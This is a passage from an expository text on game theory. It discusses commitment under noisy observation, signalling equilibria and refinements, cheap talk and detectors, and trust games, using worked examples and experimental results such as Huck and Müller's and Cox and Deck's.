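In both of these pure equilibria, information is worth nothing, because a follower who sees the leader's move and one who infers it make the same choice and get the same payoff. For the same reason, Bagwell's follower ignores her signal and Várdy's refuses to pay for information. Between the two thresholds, the leader has to randomise, playing L two-thirds of the time. A follower who sees his move then earns 10/3 on average and one who doesn't earns 8/3, so seeing it is worth 2/3.

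Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object that this reasoning works only if players do not make "a distinction between equilibrium beliefs and observed facts". The follower has to be as sure of L when she has only deduced it as she would be if she had seen it. In practice she might wonder whether the leader is rational, what he wants or what he expects of her, and any such doubt gives her a reason to look at what he did.

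The objection matches the difference between knowledge and full belief. The follower in Bagwell's argument assigns probability 1 to L, but she doesn't know, in the partition sense, that L was played, because she could receive the same signal after a deviation. Even so, under Bayes' rule, no signal that L could have produced can lower that probability.

A small chance of a slip can be enough to make her follow the signal. Suppose the leader aims for L but plays C by mistake one time in a hundred, and the signal is also wrong one time in a hundred. When signal C arrives, a wrong signal and a real slip are equally likely, each with a probability of 0.99 × 0.01. She is then only 50% sure that he played L, which is below 2/3, so she plays C. Because she follows the signal, the leader gets 6.97 on average when he plays L and 6.04 when he plays C, so he aims for L. This is an equilibrium in which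 neither player deliberately randomises. It is the only equilibrium if slips are still rare but happen more than about 2% of the time.

The same doubt isn't enough to make the follower act on a worse signal. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time and the leader still slips only 1% of the time, the follower is about 92% sure of L after signal C, and she is right to ignore the signal. The leader's advantage in this game therefore depends on how the follower's doubt compares with the noise. At low noise levels, she acts on signal C only if her doubt is at least about half as large as the error rate. Bagwell's argument sets the doubt at zero, so she ignores the signal if there is any noise at all.

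Doubt about the leader's aims has a similar effect. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi 1999) gives the leader private information, such as his production costs. The follower may be certain of the leader's strategy and still not know his action, because the strategy prescribes different outputs for different costs. She therefore has a reason to heed the signal of his action, which gives him a reason to influence it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer quote the result that, with small noise, every equilibrium outcome is close to the one with perfect observation, except perhaps over a range of costs where all leaders choose the same action.

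Morgan and Várdy reach a compatible conclusion in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013). They show that a small fee for observation destroys the value of commitment in many standard models of competition in quantities or prices. They also show that this value returns if the players are less than fully rational, for instance if they make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more.

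The leader keeps his advantage as long as the follower responds to the signal, even if she gains nothing from it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer therefore go too far in concluding that a follower who is free to ignore the signal must gain from it for the leader to have an advantage. In the mixed equilibrium close to L at 1% noise, the follower is indifferent between F and C after signal C. The leader earns 6.98 and she earns 2.01 on average, which she would also earn by ignoring the signal and always playing F.

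### Experiments

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction with students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game has the same structure as the one above, so the same letters are used here, though the instructions called the moves "left" and "right". When the leader played L and the follower played F, the leader got 4.80 German marks and the follower got 2.40. When both played C, the leader got 3.20 and the follower got 4.80. A leader who played C against F got 6.40, and one who played L against C got 1.60.

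Three groups of 40 people, half of them leaders, played five rounds with full feedback, and nobody met the same opponent twice. In one group, the follower saw the leader's actual choice. In the other two, the leader wrote his choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong move on the outside. The follower wrote a reply on the sealed envelope before opening it. The move shown on the outside was wrong 1% of the time in one group and 10% in the other. Another 22 people played ten rounds with the 10% error rate.

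| Noise | Leaders playing L, first round | Leaders playing L, last round | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

In both noisy conditions, leaders moved towards L as they gained experience, even though most began with C when noise was 10%. Bagwell's pure equilibrium implies that they would learn to play C instead. With 1% noise, leaders played L even more often than with none. Huck and Müller attribute this difference partly to boredom in the group without noise, where some people seemed to try C for a change.

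L was profitable for leaders because followers in the noisy games answered signal L with C only about 8% of the time, whereas the pure equilibrium requires them to always do so. Followers who saw the leader's actual move answered L with C about 10% of the time. People therefore treated a fallible signal much like the move itself, and leaders learned to rely on this.

Huck and Müller read the last rounds as tentative support for van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. The leaders' choices fit its prediction fairly well, which is that they play L 99% of the time at 1% noise and 90% at 10%. The followers' choices fit less well. At 10% noise, the equilibrium predicts that they answer signal C with F 37.5% of the time, but they did so in only 10 of 84 cases (12%) over all rounds of the two 10% sessions. Huck and Müller caution that they had too few replies to signal C in the last rounds for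 a good test.

A simpler account is that the followers believed the signal and were right to, given how the leaders behaved. In the ten-round session, leaders played L 71% of the time. At that rate, a follower who received signal C should have thought L only about 21% likely, so C was clearly her best reply. Even without noise, nearly a quarter of the leaders' choices were C. These followers never had the near-certainty about the leader on which Bagwell's argument depends, as one would expect from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's objection. Huck and Müller also suspect that moving first in time may itself help players settle on the leader's preferred equilibrium.

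Morgan and Várdy (2004), in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, tested the version in which the follower pays to look. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders kept their advantage when the fee was low and lost it when the fee was high. Pure-equilibrium theory predicts that any fee removes the advantage, so the low-fee result again favours a mixed equilibrium or real doubt about the leader. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also cite two experiments from 2006 in which chance decided whether the follower saw the move. In those experiments, the leaders' advantage tended to grow with the probability that the move was seen, roughly as the theory predicts.

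## What must each side know in a signalling game?

In the leader and follower games, the hidden fact was an action, so the follower could work it out from the leader's payoffs or strategy. In a signalling game, the hidden fact is a state, such as a worker's temperament, which the firm cannot work out from payoffs alone. But the worker knows the state and may act differently because of it, so the firm can learn about it from what the worker does.

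Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, traces the idea of signalling to two early models. In Michael Spence's model, able workers get an education to distinguish themselves from less able ones. In Amotz Zahavi's, animals advertise their fitness through traits that handicap them, as when a strong deer grows extra large antlers to show that it can survive with them.

### What the model assumes

Chance first draws the state. The sender observes it and chooses a message, and the receiver observes the message and chooses an action. A message can be any visible act, such as getting a degree or offering a warranty. In the job market model, write T for the worker's temperament, D1 for the decision about university and D2 for the firm's decision about hiring. The arrows among them are:

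```
T ----> D1 ----> D2
```

There is no arrow from T to D2 because the firm does not see the worker's temperament. If it did, it would have no use for the degree.

These links settle what each side observes, but not what the receiver can conclude from a message. For that he needs Bayes' rule:

Pr(t | m) = σ(m | t) p(t) / Σ σ(m | t′) p(t′)

Here p(t) is the prior probability of state t, σ(m | t) is the probability that the sender's strategy assigns to message m in that state, and the sum runs over all states. The receiver observes m but has no information link from p or σ, so he must already know them.

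The firm's inference from a degree depends heavily on both the prior and how often each type of worker gets one. In the earlier example, half of all workers are hard-working, and 80% of hard-working workers but only 20% of lazy ones get a degree, so a graduate is 80% likely to be hard-working. If only one worker in ten were hard-working, that probability would drop to 31%. If lazy workers also got degrees 80% of the time, the firm would learn nothing from a degree, whatever the prior.

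The worker needs to know less. Hammond and colleagues show that if the worker's rule must be good for both temperaments, the prior is irrelevant to it once the firm's rule is fixed. The worker has already observed the state and uses the prior only to predict what the firm will do.

For an equilibrium, it is enough that each side correctly expects the other's strategy and responds well to it. Most models assume much more. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, state the usual assumption that everything about the game except the state is common knowledge. Common knowledge is one explanation of how each side might come to expect the other's strategy.

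### When lazy workers can afford to copy

Recall that a job is worth 5 to the worker, that university costs 1 for the hard-working and 2 for the lazy, and that the firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one and −1 for rejecting a hard one. If the firm thinks that a worker is hard-working with probability b, it prefers to hire when

3b − 2(1 − b) ≥ −b, which means b ≥ 1/3.

A degree cannot fully reveal temperament at these costs because lazy workers would also gain by going to college. The reverse pattern, in which only lazy workers go, fails because going would cost them 2 and lose them the job.

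With equal numbers of hard-working and lazy people, Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium:

- Nobody goes to university, and the firm hires everybody who turns up without a degree.
- Half of the hard workers go and no lazy ones do. The firm hires every graduate and 80% of the others.
- Everybody goes. The firm hires every graduate, and would hire a non-graduate at most 60% of the time.

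In the middle case, a hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 0.8 × 5 = 4 without one, and so is willing to randomise. A lazy worker gets only 3 with a degree and 4 without one, and so doesn't get a degree. There is one hard worker for every two lazy ones among non-graduates, so the firm believes a non-graduate is hard-working with probability exactly 1/3. At that belief, the firm is also willing to randomise.

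In this equilibrium, the firm is certain that a worker with a degree is hard-working. Lazy workers could get degrees too, but they don't bother because the firm hires most non-graduates anyway. If a worker has no degree, the firm can't be sure whether they are hard-working or lazy.

The firm's average payoff is 0.5 in all three cases. Even when it can identify some of the hard workers, it does no better than if it hired everybody, because hiring non-graduates is never worse than rejecting them. In this version, degrees only cost the workers money, lowering their average payoff from 5 when nobody gets one to 4 when some hard workers do and 3.5 when everybody does.

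If hard workers are rarer, the degree can become the ambiguous message instead. Suppose only one worker in five is hard-working. There is then an equilibrium in which every hard worker and half of the lazy ones go to university. The firm knows that anyone without a degree is lazy, but a graduate is hard-working with probability only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. The firm hires 40% of graduates, which leaves lazy workers indifferent about going to university, because 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 0, while hard workers gain 1.

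### When copying costs too much

If the lazy worker's cost of university rises from 2 to 6 and nothing else changes, the revealing code is an equilibrium. Hard workers get 4 by going and 0 by staying away, while a lazy worker who went would get 5 − 6 = −1. Sobel calls this a *separating* equilibrium, and an equilibrium in which everyone sends the same message a *pooling* one. The separating equilibrium here does not depend on how common hard workers are.

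If at least a third of workers are hard-working, there is also a pooling equilibrium in which nobody goes and the firm hires everybody. If there are equal numbers of hard-working and lazy workers, the firm gets 0.5 from pooling and 1.5 from separation. Both types of worker prefer pooling, because under separation the lazy aren't hired and the hard-working get 4 instead of 5.

In every one of these equilibria, the firm observes the same thing, namely whether the worker has a degree. With equal numbers of hard-working and lazy people, it concludes:

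| Lazy worker's cost | Who goes to university | Chance that a graduate is hard-working | Chance that a non-graduate is hard-working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 6 | Nobody | undefined | 50% |
| 2 or 6 | Half of the hard-working | 100% | 33% |
| 2 | Everybody | 50% | undefined |
| 6 | All of the hard-working | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, the firm is certain, and its belief would follow a change in the state. If something had made a lazy worker hard-working before the decision about university, the worker would have gone and the firm would have drawn the right conclusion. But if a lazy worker goes to university by mistake, the firm is just as certain and is wrong. The firm learns about the state only through the worker's choice, and how well it interprets that choice depends on how well it knows the worker's strategy.

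Separation would be possible even at the original costs if workers could vary how much they study. Under Sobel's *single-crossing condition*, if a less able sender is willing to send a higher message for some reward, a more able one strictly prefers to. Hard-working people have this kind of advantage because study costs them half as much. If costs rise in proportion to the time spent, studying for two and a half times as long as the usual course would cost the lazy 5, as much as the job is worth, and the hard-working 2.5. Hammond and colleagues describe the usual course as three years, so the hard workers would have to study for seven and a half years.

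Sobel points out an awkward feature of such equilibria, which is that the amount of signalling the able must do depends on which less able types exist and not on how many there are. If only one worker in a million were lazy, the other 999,999 would all still get degrees, though none of them would need to if that one worker were absent.

### Messages that no strategy predicts

The entries marked "undefined" in the table are cases where Bayes' rule gives 0/0. If nobody goes to university in equilibrium, the receiver can't infer from the strategy what sort of person a graduate would be. Nash equilibrium lets the receiver respond to such a message in any way. A stricter and more common requirement is that the response be the best one for *some* belief, but that belief can be anything.

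This freedom can support very different outcomes. In the equilibrium where everybody goes to university, people go because the firm would turn away many of those who didn't. The firm would do that only if it believed a non-graduate had at most a one-in-three chance of being hard-working. It never meets a non-graduate, so it never finds out whether that belief is right.

Game theorists have proposed several rules for interpreting unexpected messages. Under the *intuitive criterion*, which Sobel credits to In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, the receiver rules out any state in which the sender could not gain from the message whatever the response, provided that the sender could gain in some other state. Suppose again that one worker in five is hard-working, that nobody goes to university and that the firm hires nobody. If a degree costs the lazy 6, they could not gain from one even if it guaranteed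 them the job. A firm that unexpectedly meets a graduate should therefore conclude that the graduate is hard-working, and hire. Hard workers can foresee this, so they go to university and the equilibrium no longer holds.

If a degree costs lazy workers 2, they could also gain from one, so the intuitive criterion has no effect. Under a stronger rule, D1, the firm attributes an unexpected degree to the type that would gain from the widest range of responses. Hard workers would gain from a degree if the firm hired graduates more than 20% of the time, and lazy workers only if it did so more than 40% of the time. The firm therefore attributes the degree to a hard worker, and the equilibrium again fails.

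D1 doesn't always eliminate waste. Suppose there are equal numbers of lazy and hard-working people, the cost is 2, and everybody goes to university in equilibrium. The lazy would gain from skipping university if the firm hired more than 60% of non-graduates, but the hard-working would gain only if it hired more than 80%. Under D1, the firm must therefore take a missing degree as proof of laziness, and that belief keeps everybody enrolling. In Sobel's standard model, where messages can be any size and wages rise with the employer's opinion of the worker, a slightly longer course would break up the pool. That can't happen here because a degree is the highest signal available.

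These rules are theories of how a rational person would explain a surprise, not something the receiver learns from the game, and theorists still disagree about them. Zeng (2025) proposes a criterion called persuasiveness, which can choose between equilibria even when messages do not directly affect payoffs. The standard rules cannot do that because, as Sobel explains, any equilibrium of such a game can be rewritten so that the sender uses every message with some probability, leaving no surprises to interpret.

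### Players cannot signal what they do not know

A better justified restriction on beliefs after a surprise is "no signalling what you don't know", which Fudenberg and Tirole (1991) introduced in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, restate it as the requirement that a player not treat an opponent's deviation as correlated with information that neither of them has.

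*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) gives an example of what goes wrong without it. A state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Player 1 does not observe the state but chooses a test that will report on it. Player 2 sees which test player 1 chose and its result, then either acts or does nothing. Acting gives her 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0, and doing nothing gives her 0. Player 1 always wants her to act.

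His best test always reports "1" in state 1 and reports "1" half the time in state 0. After a report of "1", state 1 has probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, which is just enough to make acting worthwhile. With this test, she acts 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a test that is always right.

Yet under the weakest definition of equilibrium, he may have to choose the accurate test. Suppose she expects him to choose it, and would be sure that the state was 0 if he chose the other test and it reported "1". She would then do nothing, so he has no reason to switch. Her belief does not violate Bayes' rule, because his switch had probability zero. But she would be treating his choice of test as a clue to the state, which he has never seen.

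A causal graph shows what is wrong with that. Let X be a state and D a decision that does not influence it, and suppose that no information link runs from X to D. Then for any decision rule that gives action d a positive probability,

Pr(x | d, pa_D) = Pr(x | pa_D).

Once we know what the player at D observed, the action gives us no further information about X. This is true for any decision rule, including one with slips, however rare. The condition extends this result to actions of probability zero. Player 1's decision has no parents, so his choice of test should leave player 2's belief at 50%, and only the report should change it.

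The condition does not restrict the firm's beliefs in the job market, because the worker observes T. It would restrict them if workers were unsure whether they were hard-working. Suppose that half of them are, and that each worker knows only the result of a personality test that is right 80% of the time. An unexpected degree can then reveal at most the test result, so the firm's probability that the worker is hard-working must stay between 20% and 80%.

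Merotto and Wolitzky think the condition should be dropped in some situations. In their example, each of three firms gets 0 if it doesn't invest, and the number of firms that invest minus 1.5 if it does. Firms A and B decide at the same time, then C decides after seeing only B's choice. In equilibrium all three invest. Suppose C is surprised to see B stay out. C gains 0.5 by investing if A has invested and loses 0.5 if A has not. The condition requires C to remain sure that A invested, because B never saw A's choice. Merotto and Wolitzky would allow C to suspect that an unforeseen shock has hit both A and B.

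C's suspicion is compatible with the causal reading. A shock that affects two firms is a common cause, and a graph without it is missing a variable. The structural version of Hammond and colleagues' causal games gives each variable its own independent source of randomness, so a shared shock has to appear in the graph. Once the graph includes the shock with a probability above zero, C can use Bayes' rule. C should invest if B is at least as likely to have slipped alone as to have been hit by a shock that also kept A out. The condition rules out correlations that no causal path produces.

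### When the hidden thing is an action

Firms often hide their own choices, such as the quality of a product or the terms of a private contract. *Signaling Private Choices* (In and Wright, 2018) studies games in which the sender makes such a hidden choice along with others that the receiver can see, at least in part. The receiver has no prior from nature about the hidden choice, so he has to infer it from what he sees and the sender's payoffs.

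Suppose a manufacturer secretly chooses high or low quality and openly decides whether to offer a warranty. High quality costs 3. A warranty costs 1 in repairs if quality is high and 5 if it is low. Regular customers will buy in any case, so the manufacturer bears these costs whatever a new buyer does. The new buyer would pay 6, gaining 2 if quality is high and losing 4 if it is low.

Low quality costs the manufacturer 3 less than high quality without a warranty, but with a warranty high quality costs less, at 4 in total rather than 5. A buyer who knows these costs can therefore infer high quality from a warranty and low quality from its absence. The manufacturer offers the warranty, makes a high-quality product, and earns 6 − 4 = 2.

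But there is also an equilibrium with no warranty, a bad product and no sale. It survives because the buyer would take an unexpected warranty for a trick and refuse to buy. "No signalling what you don't know" does not rule this out, since the manufacturer knows the quality. In and Wright's remedy is to accept only solutions that survive a particular reordering of the sender's moves. Here, we can let the manufacturer choose the warranty first and the quality second. The buyer sees the same things as before, but everything after the warranty is now a subgame in which high quality is the better choice. Subgame perfection therefore requires the buyer to expect high quality, which eliminates the bad equilibrium.

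In and Wright prove that, in a class of these games with one sender, the hidden choice can keep some commitment value and the sender has to exaggerate the signal. The manufacturer's case illustrates both results. If buyers could see quality, he would make a good product without a warranty and earn 3. If they could see neither quality nor a warranty, he would earn nothing from them. With the warranty he earns 2, but he has to pay for a promise that nobody would need if quality were visible. The leader in Bagwell's game had no second, perfectly visible move to make his hidden one believable.

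The buyer's inference still depends on the manufacturer's reasons for offering the warranty. If the factory makes a bad batch by mistake, the warranty looks the same and the buyer is wrong about the quality.

### Free talk, proof and detectors

A degree works as a message because some senders find it harder to earn than others do. If workers could only *say* that they were hard-working, all of them would, and the firm would learn nothing from the claim. Free messages, or *cheap talk*, can carry information only if senders in different states want different things from the receiver.

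Sobel describes a model that he developed with Vincent Crawford, in which the two sides' interests partly align. Suppose that the right budget for a public project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An adviser knows the figure, but the official who sets the budget does not. The official wants to spend exactly the right amount, the adviser wants to spend 0.1 more, and each loses the square of the distance between the amount spent and their ideal. The adviser cannot credibly report the exact figure, because an adviser who expected to be believed would add 0.1. The most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", to which the official responds by spending 0.15 and 0.65 respectively. The boundary is 0.3 because an adviser who knows that this is the right figure wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, and so is indifferent between the messages.

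The adviser observes the state perfectly, but the official learns only which part of the range it lies in. He also has to know the adviser's bias to interpret the message. If the bias were 0.05, the boundary between two such messages would be at 0.4, and the same word "low" would cover a larger part of the range.

At the other extreme, the sender may be able to prove things. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can prove that she plays at least this well by playing, but can't prove that she plays no better. If every pianist wants the audience to think highly of her, the best will play. The audience then knows that anyone who doesn't play is not among the best, so the next best gain by playing too, and so on, until refusing to play marks a pianist as one of the worst. The audience learns every pianist's skill, by hearing those who play and drawing inferences about those who don't, and nobody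 wastes resources on signals such as degrees or antlers.

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) covers the cases between cheap talk and proof. The sender always wants the receiver to guess the state wrongly, so no equilibrium is fully revealing. A detector raises an alarm with probability β when the message is false and α when it is true. If α and β are equal, the alarms carry no information about whether the message is true, and the game is ordinary cheap talk. If the detector is perfect, the game becomes one of proof.

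In the causal graph, arrows run from the state and the message to the alarm, and from the alarm to the receiver's decision. The state now affects what the receiver sees even if the sender always sends the same message. The receiver updates twice, first using the sender's strategy to interpret the message and then using the detector's error rates to interpret the alarm.

Network security supplies a case. Defenders set up decoy servers, or honeypots, that pose as real ones, and attackers have tools to spot them. Suppose that 30% of servers are decoys and that all of them claim to be real. The claim is worthless, as the defender's bold front was in the war game. Now give the attacker a detector that catches 80% of decoys and wrongly flags 10% of real servers. A server that sets off no alarm is real with probability

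(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 91%,

and one that sets it off is real with probability of about 23%. The attacker has learned this without any help from the defender's strategy, beyond knowing that every server makes the same claim.

A detector also changes how senders behave. Pawlick and colleagues find that good detectors eliminate some of the equilibria in which nobody randomises. Detectors tuned to catch more lies encourage more honesty than detectors tuned to avoid false alarms. Receivers do best when the rates of missed lies and false alarms are equal. Even the deceptive sender sometimes gains from a more accurate detector.

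### Signalling without common knowledge

The philosopher David Lewis used signalling games in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how words and signs could get their meanings without a prior agreement. His players want the same thing. In his best-known example, a sexton hangs one lantern in a church tower if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, and Paul Revere rides out with the right warning. The opposite code would have worked just as well. A single lantern would look the same to Revere under either code but mean something different.

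For Lewis, a code is a convention if the people involved follow it, expect each other to follow it, and want to follow it as long as the others do. He also required all this to be common knowledge. The sexton hangs one lantern because he expects Revere to read it as "land", and Revere reads it that way because he knows what the sexton expects. These expectations can begin with a precedent or an obvious resemblance.

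Brian Skyrms, also a philosopher, asked whether players who cannot reason about each other could reach the same outcome. In one model, the sender has an urn for each state, containing balls marked with the possible signals. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls marked with the possible acts. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state, and the receiver draws one from the urn for the signal sent. Each then puts the ball back, adding another of the same kind if the act suits the state. Early successes happen by chance, but each one makes the players more likely to repeat the signal and act that produced it.

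Skyrms and three co-authors proved in 2009 that players who learn from past successes approach a perfect code with probability 1 when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The sender has to observe the state, the receiver has to observe the signal, and both have to find out whether they succeeded. Neither needs to have a prior, know the other's payoffs or know that there is another player. In a mechanised game, the arrow from the sender's rule to the receiver's would represent the effect of past successes rather than an inference.

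The result does not extend far beyond that simplest case. If one state occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signals and always chooses the act for that state succeeds 90% of the time, and learners can get stuck doing this. With three equally likely states, two may end up sharing a signal while the third has two signals. The receiver then has to guess between the two states that share a signal, and the players succeed only two times in three. A minority of simulated runs end this way. Players who could reason about each other would see that one signal was redundant.

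Skyrms's model also depends heavily on shared interests. When a code starts to form between the sexton and Revere, every success strengthens it for both. But if workers and a firm start to form a code and lazy workers can easily get a degree, they also learn to get one each time the firm hires a graduate.

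## What must each side know in a trust game?

In a trust game, the trustor decides whether to hand something valuable, usually money, to the trustee, who then decides whether to reward her or keep it all. Lending to a friend without a contract and paying a builder in advance both have this structure. The trustor moves first, so she has to infer an action the trustee has not yet taken, whereas the firm in a signalling game has to infer a state that already exists, such as a worker's temperament.

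### The investment game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the best-known version of the trust game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). The trustor has $10 and can send any part of it to an anonymous trustee. The experimenters triple whatever she sends, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to send back. A trustee who cares only about money keeps everything. A trustor who foresees this sends nothing, and the two miss the chance to share up to $30.

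In one trust game experiment, each pair played only once, and not even the experimenters could link a decision to a person. This ruled out reputation, contracts and threats of punishment as reasons to cooperate. Cox and Deck (2006) report in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* that 28 of the 32 trustors still sent more than the smallest possible sum, and that 11 of those 28 got back more than they had sent. The link between trust and reciprocity was stronger in a second treatment, where participants first saw a summary of how earlier participants had played.

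Berg and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour and that trustors take it into account. If so, the trustors in their experiment expected too much of it. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that these trustors lost money on average, as trustors have in many later studies. If people saw trust purely as an investment, they would have to keep misjudging its returns.

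### What each side observes

A game with only two choices for each player makes the trustor's problem easier to see. It comes from Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, who study what changes if the trustor can pay to simulate the trustee. Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, which he can use to make a profit of $40,000. If he cooperates, they split the profit, and if he defects, he keeps her money. In thousands of dollars, with the trustor's payoff first:

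| | Trustee cooperates | Trustee defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustor trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Trustor walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The trustor makes decision D1, and the trustee makes decision D2. An information link runs from D1 to D2, because the trustee can see whether he has the money. A link back from D2 to D1 would create a loop, which a causal graph doesn't allow. So the trustor can only infer what the trustee will do, however much she finds out about him.

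The dependence between their decision rules runs the other way. Once he has the money, the trustee gets 100 by defecting and 20 by cooperating, so his best reply to trust is the same whatever rule she follows. Her best rule depends on his. With Π1 and Π2 for the two rules and Θ2 for the trustee's payoff table, and leaving out the payoffs themselves:

```
Π1 <---- Π2 <---- Θ2      rules and payoff table
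|        |
v        v
D1 ----> D2               moves
```

Let q be the probability that the trustee would cooperate if she trusted him. Walking out gives her 0, and trusting gives her an expected

20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100.

She should therefore trust him only if q is greater than 100/120 = 5/6, or about 83%. Even if she thinks that four in five trustees are honest, she should not trust him. The threshold is high because she could lose five times as much as she could gain.

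If the trustee's payoffs are the ones in the table, and she knows this and knows that he is rational, then q = 0, meaning she is certain that he would defect. Her own knowledge of these facts is enough, as in the matching example, and they don't need to be common knowledge. She walks out, and both get 0 although both would prefer 20. She has inferred part of his strategy rather than an action, since he never gets to act.

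A selfish trustee needs to know much less. He only needs to know his own payoffs, and he doesn't have to see whether she trusted him, because defecting pays more if she did and makes no difference if she didn't. If the players' selfishness and rationality were common knowledge, he could infer from being trusted that one of these assumptions was false, but he would still defect. So if trustees in an experiment behave differently depending on what they have seen, at least some of them must care about more than their own money in the current game.

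### Ways out

Trust can become rational if we drop one of the assumptions behind this argument. Suppose a share q of trustees prefer to cooperate, and the trustor doesn't know her trustee's type. She should then trust only if q is above 5/6.

The trustor may instead know the trustee's preferences, which may not be selfish. If half of all trustees are cooperators and trustors can recognise them, half of the pairs get 20 each. If trustors cannot recognise them, they should all walk out, because a 50% chance of meeting a cooperator is well below the threshold for trusting.

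A promise helps only if the trustee would be worse off for breaking it, for example because he would feel guilty or dislikes lying. Otherwise it is cheap talk, and the trustor learns nothing from it.

A record of past conduct drops the assumption that each game stands alone. It is evidence about what kind of person the trustee is, and it gives selfish trustees a reason to behave well while others are going to see the result. Suppose that 70% of trustees always cooperate and the rest are selfish. In a single game, nobody should trust them. Now let each trustee meet two trustors in turn, and let the second see how he treated the first. In one equilibrium, selfish trustees cooperate with the first trustor 7 times out of 15. She therefore faces a probability of cooperation of

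0.7 + 0.3 × 7/15 = 84%,

which is just enough for her to trust. If the trustee cooperates, the second trustor thinks he is a genuine cooperator with probability 0.7/0.84 = 5/6. She is indifferent between trusting him and walking out, and trusts him four times out of five. A selfish trustee is then indifferent too, because he gets 100 by defecting at once and 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 100 by waiting.

With two games, the share of genuine cooperators only has to exceed (5/6)², or about 69%. With ten games and a complete record, it has to exceed (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a few genuine cooperators can make it worthwhile for everyone to cooperate until near the end.

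### Does the trustee respond to an action or an intention?

A trustee who observes that he has the money may not know whether the trustor meant to give it to him. Cox and Deck used this uncertainty to separate the trustee's response to the situation from his response to the trustor's intention. In their game, both players get $10 if the trustor exits. If she trusts him and he cooperates, she gets $15 and he gets $25. If he defects, she gets nothing and he gets $40.

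In the main treatment, there was a 25% chance that the computer would reverse the trustor's choice. The trustee saw the result but not whether the computer had changed it. In another treatment, a coin flip replaced the trustor's choice. Cox and Deck compared these with their earlier results from the ordinary game and from a "dictator" version, in which the second player simply chose between the two divisions of the money:

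| How the trustee came to have the choice | Trustees who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The trustor chose to trust | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| The trustor chose, with a 25% chance of reversal | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| A coin flip | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| No earlier move | 8 of 24 (33%) |

The trustee chose between the same sums of money in every row. About a third of trustees cooperated even when nobody had trusted them, which suggests plain generosity. The rest of the cooperation in the ordinary game appears to be a response to the trustor's intention.

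Cox and Deck conclude that trustees give trustors the benefit of the doubt, because 55% is not significantly below 64%. But the result fits equally well with trustees who weighed the doubt. Only 20 of the 59 trustors in this treatment, or 34%, chose to trust. The probability that a trustee who had the money owed it to a deliberate choice was therefore

(0.34 × 0.75) / (0.34 × 0.75 + 0.66 × 0.25) ≈ 61%.

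If cooperation rose in proportion to this probability, from 34% when nobody intended to trust to 64% when somebody certainly did, about 52% of trustees would cooperate. Twenty trustees are too few to distinguish this from trustees giving the full benefit of the doubt. Even the difference between 55% and 34% is only borderline significant (p = 0.057, one-sided).

The possibility of reversal also reduced trust, from half of trustors in the ordinary game to 34% here. Reversal is as likely to change a decision to exit as a decision to trust, so for a trustor who cares only about her average earnings, the threshold stays at 10/15, or two-thirds. She should become more cautious only if she expects less cooperation. Cox and Deck suggest that trustors failed to foresee how forgiving trustees would be. Trustors may also have been right to hold back, because with 55% cooperation, trusting earned $8.25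 on average, while exiting paid $10.

A trustee's inferences about the trustor's intention also depend on the trustor's alternatives. Cox and Deck use this to explain an experiment by Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck, in which a simulated legal system caught and penalised defectors with some probability. Trustees cooperated 75% of the time when this probability was low, only 30% when it was intermediate, and 86% when it was high. A high probability made cooperation the selfish choice. At the intermediate level, the law protected trustors well enough that even a suspicious one would go ahead, so going ahead was no longer a sign of trust.

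### Trust that the trustee cannot see

In *Experimental Examination of Behavior in a Sequential versus Simultaneous Trust Game*, Servátka, Tucker and Vadovič varied whether the trustee knew how much the trustor had sent. The trustor had 10 New Zealand dollars, and the experimenters tripled whatever she sent. The trustee could return either half of the tripled sum or nothing, so the trustor could expect to gain by sending money only if the chance of getting half back was above two-thirds. The trustee saw the amount before choosing in the sequential treatment but not in the simultaneous one.

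| | Trustee saw the amount | Trustee did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent | $6.59 | $5.22 |
| Trustors who sent everything | 21 of 41 (51%) | 9 of 37 (24%) |
| Trustees who returned half after a full transfer | 19 of 21 (90%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Trustees who returned half after anything less | 1 of 20 (5%) | 9 of 28 (32%) |

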